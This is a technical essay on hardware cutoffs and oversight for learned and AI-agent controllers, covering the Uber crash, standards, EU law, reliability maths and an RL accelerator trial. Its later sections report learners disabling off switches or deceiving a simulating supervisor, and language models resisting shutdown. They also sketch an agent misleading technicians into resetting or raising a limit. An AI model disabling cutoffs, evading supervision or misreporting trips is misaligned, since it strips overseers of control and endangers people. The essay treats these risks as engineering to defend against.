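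The Board found that Uber had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" by switching off Volvo's systems without an equally capable replacement, which made testing on public roads riskier. Requiring such a replacement is a more useful rule than never allowing protection to be disconnected, because Uber could have switched off Volvo's braking safely if its own software had braked at least as well.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had solved both technical problems by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. It also removed action suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so that result does not show how often the car would have braked needlessly at the higher speed. In Uber's own simulation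 of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

### How people choose a limit

Action suppression cost the car a second, in which it travelled about 19 metres. Uber's jerk limit probably mattered just as much. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left when the software recognised the emergency. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the pedestrian at that point. If the software had started braking immediately, and the brakes had followed its commands exactly, the impact speeds would have been roughly:

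| Maximum deceleration | Jerk limit | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit at the time) | 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² | 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | 23 mph |
| 9 m/s² (about the most the road allowed) | 20 m/s³ | 16 mph |

The actual impact was at 39 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have lowered the impact speed by only about 4 mph. A limit on jerk makes sense for ordinary driving because it keeps the ride smooth and gives following drivers time to react, but in this emergency it left the software almost unable to brake. A limit that is cautious in one situation can be dangerous in another, so whoever sets it has to know which harm it is meant to prevent.

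A cutoff's limit has to lie between normal operation and damage, with room for overshoot and measurement error. The manufacturer can supply some of the figures needed to set it, but only the owner has the others. For example, a laboratory centrifuge might be able to spin at 15,000 revolutions per minute, while the rotor a technician has just fitted is rated for 10,000. The force on the rotor grows with the square of the speed, so a limit copied from the centrifuge's manual, though correct for the motor, would allow 2.25 times the force that the rotor can safely take.

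A development team loses time with every false trip, while a missed trip may harm a stranger, so it is sensible for someone outside the team to approve any bypass or increase in a limit, and to set a date when the bypass ends. After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department, made its operational safety and training staff independent of development and testing, and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

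### The Model Hardware Standard

An AI agent that operates many instruments needs to know the limits of each one. Much of this information is in paper manuals or known only to experienced staff. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for AI agents to find and operate laboratory and factory equipment. The company began developing it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre in Virginia.

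MHS gives each device a driver, a program that translates simple requests such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into the device's own commands. The user describes the device in ordinary language in the driver's tags, either by writing them directly or by answering an AI agent's questions about the equipment. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits will apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives a robot arm's speed and angles as examples of such limits. According to Strands Agents, a project that is adding MHS to its robot software, devices also declare their interlocks and emergency stops, and agents work within all of these by default.

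This is better than making the agent guess. It also suits agents because they can write scripts that run several devices without reasoning about each step, and a limit in the driver could still apply while the script runs.

However, the standard carries only the number someone enters. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a common driver "cannot infer accurate limits" or guarantee that the tags are complete. If the technician enters the centrifuge's maximum speed but forgets the rotor, every agent that reads the file receives the same wrong limit. The trapped-ion gate at Duke University also depends on limits its operator entered.

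Mixing up units can also cause large errors. Suppose a user wants to limit a robot arm to 100 millimetres per second, but the driver treats the number as degrees per second. The tip of an arm one metre long could then move at up to 1.75 metres per second, more than 17 times the intended speed. Zhu and Cai therefore want drivers to include units and calibration data, and to record how recent and how uncertain each sensor reading is.

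Limits set for individual devices can also miss dangers between devices. A robot arm and a liquid dispenser can each stay within their own range of movement and still collide. A student at the University of Washington used MHS to coordinate such machines so that they could exchange sample plates without colliding, but this coordination requires information about how the machines are arranged.

If an agent fills in the tags by interviewing the user, the limits may not be independent of the agent that later runs the equipment, because both agents might misinterpret an answer in the same way. If the operating agent could also edit the tags, it could raise its own limits. Anthropic's announcement does not specify who can change a tag after setup or which component enforces the limits. A laboratory could avoid these problems by having a person check each number against the manual and then making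 the file read-only for the agent.

Anthropic acknowledges that its model, Claude, still needs expert oversight because its understanding of physical things is limited. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors in an experiment came from foam in the samples, not a software bug. Anthropic plans more safety tests and guidance on safe use before making the standard open source.

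A limit in a driver, like an action filter, acts only on commands. Even a correct limit therefore cannot turn off a heater whose relay has stuck closed. For this reason, Zhu and Cai call for certified interlocks on the devices and emergency stops that do not depend on the model.

### International guidance on AI and functional safety

The main international guidance is TR 5469, a technical report that the standards organisations ISO and IEC published in 2024. The final draft, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, such as a crowbar circuit in a power supply controlled by a neural network.

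The draft offers an example of how to classify AI by its role in a safety-related system:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make decisions automatically, as in some diagnostic tools |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
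| B2 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

For a learned controller with a separate cutoff, level C is probably a safer assumption than level D until the owner has measured how often the cutoff is needed. The draft's example for level C is an AI technique that changes how often the equipment needs its safety system. If a learned controller causes ten times as many overvoltages as the controller it replaced, a crowbar that fails on one demand in 1,000 will let through ten times as many, even if the wiring between the controller and the crowbar is perfect.

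*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a design for level D. An AI system forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves if the concentration reaches the level at which hydrogen can burn, whatever the AI predicts. Unnecessary shutdowns are expensive, and a good forecast could prevent some of them without anyone having to raise the limit.

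The early warning and automatic shutdown systems can share sensors in this design. If a shared hydrogen sensor reads too low, the operators could lose both at once, even though the software is segregated. Flehmig and colleagues tested the forecasts on recorded hydrogen releases in a test channel but did not test the complete arrangement on a ship.

Within the AI system itself, TR 5469 suggests three arrangements, which designers can combine. In the first, a non-AI backup takes over when a detector finds an unsafe condition, much as in Simplex. In the second, a supervision function uses fixed constraints to keep the AI's actions within a safe set, as an action filter does. The third compares or combines the outputs of several AI models. It protects least against shared errors, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

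TR 5469 is guidance, so leaving out a cutoff does not violate it. Flehmig and colleagues describe it as an initial guide that offers no recommendations for some gaps. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can set requirements. The comment period on the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still list the specification as a committee draft, so its requirements could change.

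### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to requiring protection that a learned controller cannot alter. Manufacturers must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A machine that learns (the regulation calls this "self-evolving behaviour") and works autonomously must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

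If machine learning performs the safety function, an independent body has to assess it before the manufacturer can sell the product. A conventional cutoff around a learned controller does not trigger this requirement, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function.

The regulation also requires most machines to have an emergency stop, which must back up other protection, not replace it. But it does not require a separate sensor, processor and actuator for every learned controller, so a manufacturer could choose another design if the risk assessment supported it.

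Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, but it does not require an automatic trip. As appropriate to the system, the people overseeing it must be able to override its output, interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state, and remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

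For a factory robot, the Machinery Regulation is likely to matter more than Article 14 of the AI Act. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the provisional agreement of May 2026 exempted AI in machinery from having to satisfy both laws. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, written after the Council adopted the changes in June, also lists machinery as a special case.

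| Text | Status in December 2026 | Independent automatic cutoff | Human able to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Published guidance | Describes the option | No binding requirement |
| TS 22440 | Draft | Not settled | Not settled |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | No general requirement, but protects the limits of safety functions | Requires an emergency stop on most machines |
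| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Required for high-risk systems |

The operator of Uber's test car could take control at any moment, as a stop-button rule requires. But a human stop works only if the person notices the danger and acts in time. A stop button that only sends a message to the AI agent's own program also does nothing if that program has frozen. An engineer can wire the button directly to the equipment's power or brakes so that it works whatever state the program is in, but Article 14 leaves that choice to the designer.

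## What changes when the controller is opaque and keeps learning

None of the five conditions depends on how the controller works, so a cutoff that meets them limits a neural network as firmly as it does a conventional control loop. But a learned controller can change how often the cutoff has to act, and it may respond to past trips. These effects come from two properties. A controller is opaque if nobody can work out its future behaviour by reading its parameters. It is adaptive if it changes its behaviour in response to results, including trips.

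Opacity and continued learning can occur separately. A neural network stops learning when engineers freeze its parameters, but it stays opaque. A self-tuning regulator keeps adapting as the load changes, but it adjusts a few numbers by a known formula, so an engineer can still calculate what it will do. A neural network that keeps training while it runs the equipment is both opaque and adaptive.

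Even a frozen network can respond to a trip if it has a memory. A recurrent network carries a running summary of its past measurements from one decision to the next. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied how overrides affect such networks in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. In their simulated drone flights, a supervisor sometimes took over the steering temporarily. The network's memory kept updating while the drone flew the supervisor's path, and the drone was more likely to hit other aircraft after the network regained control. Of the networks the team built to account for interruptions, the best had 74% fewer collisions after an override and flew just as well without one.

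An engineer could clear a converter controller's memory before restarting, but doing the same with a drone would erase its network's record of the surrounding traffic.

### Four controllers behind one cutoff

Suppose the same cutoff protects a 1 V processor rail from four controllers. The cutoff has its own sense wires and voltage reference, and when the rail reaches 1.11 V it disconnects the input and latches. The first controller is a conventional loop that follows an engineer's formula. The second is a frozen neural network, and the third is an online learner, which keeps adjusting its parameters to earn more reward. The second and third can set only a duty cycle. The fourth is an agent, a language model that can read the manuals, load new firmware into the converter and send messages to staff.

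| Condition | Conventional loop | Frozen network | Online learner | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the controller | Check the wiring and shared parts | Same check | Also look for couplings that training could exploit | Also check firmware, accounts and network access |
| Measures the harmful quantity | Yes, for overvoltage | Same | Training may increase harms that no sensor measures | The agent may find such harms by reasoning |
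| Acts in time | The circuit sets the worst case | Same | Same | Same, unless the agent can change the input voltage or other hardware settings |
| Safe tripped state | Zero volts | Same | Same, though training may respond to the trip | Same for the processor, but the agent's other tasks may be half done |
| Stays connected and correctly set | Staff may bypass it after false trips | Frequent trips may also tempt them | The trip rate can change after any update | The agent may ask staff to reset it or raise the limit |

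The frozen network does not change the bound, but it makes the number of trips harder to predict. With the online learner, trips can also change the controller's later commands.

The agent's extra risks come mostly from its access. If it could only send a target voltage to a conventional loop, it would have fewer ways to affect the cutoff than the online learner has. It could still send messages to staff, so its operator would have to restrict those messages separately.

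### How often the cutoff has to act

A cutoff can break without anyone noticing, as a crowbar does when its Zener diode fails open. Suppose such failures occur at a rate of 2 in 10 million hours, and the owner tests the cutoff once a year and repairs any fault. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's formula for a single channel, which multiplies the failure rate by the average time a fault lasts. With a yearly test, a fault lasts half a year on average, so the cutoff is unavailable for

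0.0000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0009,

or about 0.09% of the time.

If the controller causes one demand in ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.0009, or about 9 in 100,000 years. If demands are almost constant, every failure of the cutoff soon leads to an accident, so the accident rate equals the cutoff's failure rate, about 1.8 in 1,000 years, which is twenty times higher.

Between these extremes, an accident happens if the cutoff fails and a demand arrives before the next test. If demands arrive at random at a rate d per year, the tests are a year apart, and the cutoff fails F times a year, the accident rate is

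F × [1 − (1 − e⁻ᵈ) / d].

This assumes that the owner repairs the cutoff after an accident. Here F is about 0.00175.

| Demands | Years between accidents, multiplying demands by 0.09% | Years between accidents, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 11,400 | 11,800 |
| One a year | 1,140 | 1,550 |
| Ten a year | 114 | 630 |
| 1,000 a year | 1.1 | 570 |

Simple multiplication is accurate when demands are rare but far too pessimistic when they are frequent. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) report the same pattern in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*. IEC 61508 switches from one measure to the other at one demand a year. Hokstad calls this boundary somewhat arbitrary in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*. On the standard's scale, this cutoff's failure rate would meet the SIL 3 target if demands were rare, but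 only the SIL 2 target if they were frequent.

More frequent testing helps much less when demands are frequent. Monthly tests would reduce the accident rate about twelvefold with one demand in ten years. With 1,000 demands a year, they would prevent only about 1% of accidents, because a demand arrives about every nine hours, almost certainly before the next test.

Frequent trips also wear out the cutoff. A relay that can switch 100,000 times before it fails will never wear out from one trip every ten years, but one trip every ten minutes would wear it out in less than two years. Its failure rate would probably start to rise before then.

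*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) states that demands on protection of this kind usually occur between once in 10 years and once in 10,000 years. Any such figure depends partly on the controller. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that a limit of one demand a year means the equipment and its control system must not fail dangerously more than once a year. For a conventional loop, an engineer can estimate the rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of the parts and the known effects of each fault. Nobody can estimate it from a network's parameters, because the network may give a bad command even when no part has failed.

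The owner can measure the rate instead, but this is slow. After T years without a demand, the true rate is below about 3/T per year with 95% confidence. Showing that demands occur less than once every ten years therefore takes 30 years on one converter, or one year on 30 identical converters. The evidence also covers only the loads and temperatures those converters operated under.

Copies of a frozen network can share this evidence. Each update changes an online learner slightly, so 30 copies that learn separately soon become 30 different controllers. It is better to train for a while, freeze the network, count its demands on the cutoff across many machines, and repeat the count after the next update. The counter should be part of the cutoff, where the controller cannot write to it. If demands exceed the assumed rate, the owner can return to an earlier version or a conventional control loop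 before the cutoff fails.

### A learner on a particle accelerator

*First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2 Cyclotron* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in spring 2025 in which a reinforcement learning agent tuned a cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institut (PSI) in Switzerland. A cyclotron uses magnets to bend protons into a widening spiral, while resonators add energy on every turn. If the magnets and resonators are out of tune, part of the beam hits the machine. Six members of the team work for Transmutex, which is designing nuclear reactors driven by accelerators. These reactors need beams that very rarely stop.

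The learner used small neural networks trained with an algorithm called TD3. Every 10 seconds it received 14 measurements, including the timing of the beam at eight points, the losses at two more and the temperature of the magnets. It then set the current in the main coil and twelve correction coils, and the voltage of one resonator. The main magnet normally took about 60 seconds to settle after a change. The team cut this to 10 seconds by briefly pushing the current past its target, which made training on the real machine practical.

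The reward was highest when the beam's timing matched a reference and little of the beam was lost. Heavy use of the correction coils reduced the reward somewhat, and a trip reduced it much more.

PSI's own machine protection stayed in place, and the team added another layer of interlocks for the trial. These acted if a timing measurement was invalid, beam losses passed a threshold, or the current leaving the cyclotron differed from its nominal value by more than 20%. The system then returned to the last valid settings, with a small random change to avoid getting stuck. If the beam did not recover in time, the system took control away from the learner until the current had been stable for at least 40 seconds.

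Haj Tahar and colleagues tried five configurations, which differed in how many turns the protons made before they left the machine. Training used a beam of 20 microamps (µA), about a hundredth of the 2 milliamps (mA) that operators used to set up each configuration. The team counted the learner as converged once it solved every later tuning attempt in at most 10 steps.

| Turns | Starting point | Time to converge | Trips before convergence | Trips after | Total |
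|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Untrained | 4.0 hours | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| 73 | Trained on a model of the machine | 2.3 hours | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 74 | Network from the 73-turn run | 5.8 hours | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| 89 | Untrained | 0.9 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Untrained | 2.1 hours | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The paper's summary table lists the 89-turn run as pretrained, but in the text, the result without trips comes from a network trained from scratch. The counts probably cover only the added interlocks, so they do not show how often the machine's own protection acted.

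Of the 88 trips, 81 came before convergence, so the learner got better at avoiding them, but it did not stop causing them. The 72-turn run continued for about three hours after convergence and the 74-turn run for about two, and each had three trips in that time. At roughly one trip an hour, a year of such training would produce nearly 9,000 demands on the protection. TD3 adds random variation to its commands during training to find better ones, and this variation probably caused some of these trips.

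The head starts had mixed results. A model built from 63 days of past operation helped at 73 turns, but at 89 turns a network pretrained on such a model learned more slowly and less steadily than an untrained one. Reusing the 73-turn network at 74 turns led to the most trips. The operators had found 89 turns the hardest to set up, yet the learner had no trips there. With so few runs, some of this may be luck, but predicting the trip rate from either the operators' experience or the neighbouring configuration would have given badly wrong results.

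The operators also caused trips when they changed the machine from one configuration to the next:

- 72 to 73 turns: 3 trips in 10 minutes.
- 73 to 74 turns: 3 trips in 9 minutes.
- 74 to 89 turns: 7 trips in 47 minutes.
- 89 to 60 turns: none in 10 minutes.

This is about ten trips an hour, compared with about five for the learner before convergence. But the operators were tuning the machine at up to 2 mA, where losing 1% of the beam would put as much current into the machine as losing the learner's entire beam. They were also changing the configuration, while the learner started from a machine they had already set up. The two sets of trips may also have come from different interlocks. The trip rates therefore do not show that the learner was safer. Haj Tahar and colleagues acknowledge that operators generally finished a configuration change faster than the learner could train.

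After training, the team froze the networks, turned off the random variation and left them in control overnight in three of the configurations. To test recovery, they occasionally changed the settings at random, and the networks recovered without a trip. If each night's run lasted the planned 12 hours, the three runs total 36 hours without a demand. This is encouraging, but it is still consistent with a true rate of one demand every 12 hours, or about 730 a year.

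At 74 turns, beam losses rose slowly overnight while the network was frozen, and the team had to retrain it for about 30 minutes the next day to bring them back down. If an owner freezes a controller to keep its demand rate steady, the equipment may drift away from the conditions the controller learned.

In the last test, the frozen 60-turn network restored the beam in at most five steps at currents of up to 800 µA, forty times the training level, again without causing a trip. But above 300 µA, the procedure that scrambled the settings before each attempt sometimes tripped an interlock before the network could act. The team then narrowed the range of settings and the size of each step. The owner therefore has to count any demands caused by the experiment around a learner, as well as those caused by the learner itself.

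### What a learner does with trips

The PSI learner lost reward for every trip, so it had a direct reason to avoid them. Even without a penalty, a trip can affect learning because it changes which rewards the learner later collects. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) works out when this happens. It treats an interruption as an action forced on the learner, such as stepping back from a cliff, with no reward deducted for the interruption itself.

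In one of their examples, a learner chooses between two routines. The first earns 1 at every step, but every other step takes the learner through a state where an operator may force it to do something that earns nothing. The second earns 0.9 at every step and never passes through that state. The learner gives each step's reward half the weight of the one before. Without interruptions, the first routine is worth 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) and the second is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the first is worth less than 1.75, so a learner that includes interruptions in its estimates will switch to the second. In a different setting, the same calculation could favour disabling the stop button.

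Whether a learner does this depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

reward received + γ × value of the best next action,

where γ is the discount on future rewards, one half in the example. Sarsa moves its estimate towards

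reward received + γ × value of the next action actually taken.

When an operator forces a poor action, Sarsa uses that action's low value to update its estimates for the preceding steps, so those estimates fall. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best available action, as if nobody had intervened. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, while Sarsa may not. They prove that their modified version, Safe Sarsa, also eventually learns this behaviour, because it updates with an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the forced one.

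The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of situations and a learner that keeps trying every action in each of them. Interruptions must also leave the learner some chance to continue exploring, at least early on, but a latching hardware trip leaves none. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a controller's behaviour directly, could be made to ignore interruptions as easily.

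Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to action filters and other changes to a learner's commands. They tested four algorithms in a small simulation where a supervisor might stop the learner unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa much like Safe Sarsa mostly left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, and so did an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and keeps those that earn more reward.

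In another test, the learner could do a task properly for a reward of 2 or exploit a flaw for a reward of 3. Before allowing the real action, a supervisor simulated the learner's policy and aborted the task if the policy exploited the flaw. Q-learning tried the exploit every time, and the supervisor kept catching it. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy found a policy that did the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Nothing in the algorithm represents a supervisor or a plan to deceive one. It found this policy because the policy earned the most reward.

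#### Recording a trip

In a converter, the result also depends on how the training software records a trip. Suppose a network commands a duty cycle of one, the cutoff trips and the output falls to zero. If the software records the network's command followed by the loss of output, even Q-learning will attribute the loss to the command and learn to avoid that command. If the software instead records "off" as the action taken, Q-learning will attribute the loss to "off" and may go on commanding a duty cycle of one.

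A learner that ignores trips has no incentive to defeat the cutoff, but it may need the cutoff constantly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes this problem for a shield, a filter that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. In one of the paper's designs, the unsafe action is credited with whatever reward its safe replacement earns. The learner therefore never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, and the shield has to stay on after training. With the cutoff in the earlier example, such a learner could bring the accident rate close to the figure for constant demands.

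Penalising a learned controller each time the protection intervenes reduces the demands on that protection but does not remove them all. In a comparison of safety filters, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that replacing an unsafe action with a safe one and deducting reward was among the best methods. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an unshielded learner in a simulated world with patches of lava, deducting reward whenever it slipped into the lava. The learner reached a reasonable score but kept slipping in throughout training.

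For a hardware cutoff, a penalty is probably the better choice if the cutoff is independent and measures the right quantity. The learner can then avoid trips only by staying below the limit, as the owner wants. If either condition fails, the penalty rewards the learner for evading the cutoff. At PSI, for example, the added interlocks measured losses only near where the beam leaves the cyclotron. The check on the outgoing current allowed it to fall by up to 20%, or 4 µA during training, while the warning level for losses was 0.03 µA. A learner could in principle avoid the penalty by losing beam where there was no monitor, though there is no evidence that this one did.

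Penalties can also make a learner run close to the limit for long periods. A conventional loop might exceed 19 A only briefly during a fault, so an engineer may set a fast trip at 20 A even though the cable can carry only 15 A continuously. A learner rewarded for more current could hold 19.9 A all day, and the cable would produce about 1.8 times as much heat as at its rated current. The cutoff would also need a slower limit on heating.

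### Circuits that used hidden couplings

Optimisation can find and use couplings that no wiring diagram shows, as two older experiments with evolved hardware demonstrate.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used artificial evolution to configure 100 logic cells on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or external timing components. A computer started with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and bred the next generation from those that scored best. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly.

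Only 32 of the cells affected the result. Thompson traced every wire and found that some of these cells had no path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a constant value, and in one case it failed badly. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. The circuit also started to make errors at temperatures outside the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during the experiment.

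Bird and Layzell report a similar surprise in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. Layzell used artificial evolution to connect ten transistors into an oscillator producing a steady 25 kHz signal. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. One of the working oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In an earlier experiment, circuits failed without the oscilloscope that had been used to measure them.

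A learner that is penalized for trips might similarly find a switching pattern whose electrical noise disturbs the comparator. This is much less likely than in the evolution experiments, where the algorithm could rearrange the circuit itself. A network that only sends a duty cycle to an ordinary modulator has little control over the waveform's details. Katayama's network, which switches the transistor directly every microsecond, would have more control.

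The number of trips also limits what a learner can learn about the cutoff by trial and error. Thompson's experiment needed about 250,000 tests. If each trip latches and staff restart the converter ten times a day, reaching that many trips would take 68 years. With cycle-by-cycle trips in a converter switching at 600 kHz, it could take less than half a second. Modern learners may need fewer examples and can learn from near misses, but latching still makes the search much slower.

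Engineers can look for hidden couplings by testing the cutoff while the learned controller is running. They can feed a false overvoltage into the comparator and check whether it still trips at the right level and on time. They should repeat the test after further training, since a controller that did not disturb the comparator before might do so afterward.

### An agent that can reason about the cutoff

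A language-model agent can find a weakness without thousands of trips. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simple learner that discovers by random exploration that disabling a stop button earns more reward in the long run, and takes much longer to discover this if the button is further away. An agent with access to the converter's manual could read that the cutoff resets when someone cycles its bias power, and work out what to do without ever having caused a trip. Neither latching nor a clean record is therefore strong evidence of how the agent will behave in future.

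Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, though Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this evidence is still limited. An engineer can design a cutoff without knowing how common such behaviour is, because the independence condition already requires that no command from the controller can stop a trip, whether it comes from a fault, a training update or a plan.

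*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies this principle to software agents. It recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system that the agent cannot tamper with. It also recommends a range of responses, from slowing or pausing the agent to ending it, and says that whoever controls the system the agent runs on should be responsible for reversing its effects when necessary.

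On the 1 V rail, this means the agent must not be able to write to the comparator's threshold, switch its bias power or load firmware that controls either. The agent could still affect the cutoff through the staff. After a trip, it might report that electrical noise was the cause and ask a technician to reset the latch or raise the limit to 1.2 V. The report could be correct, mistaken or deliberately misleading, and the technician may be unable to tell which from the text. The cutoff should therefore keep its own record of the voltage before each trip, and the technician should use that record to decide whether to restart the converter. Whoever approves a higher limit should check the processor's rating without relying on the agent's summary.
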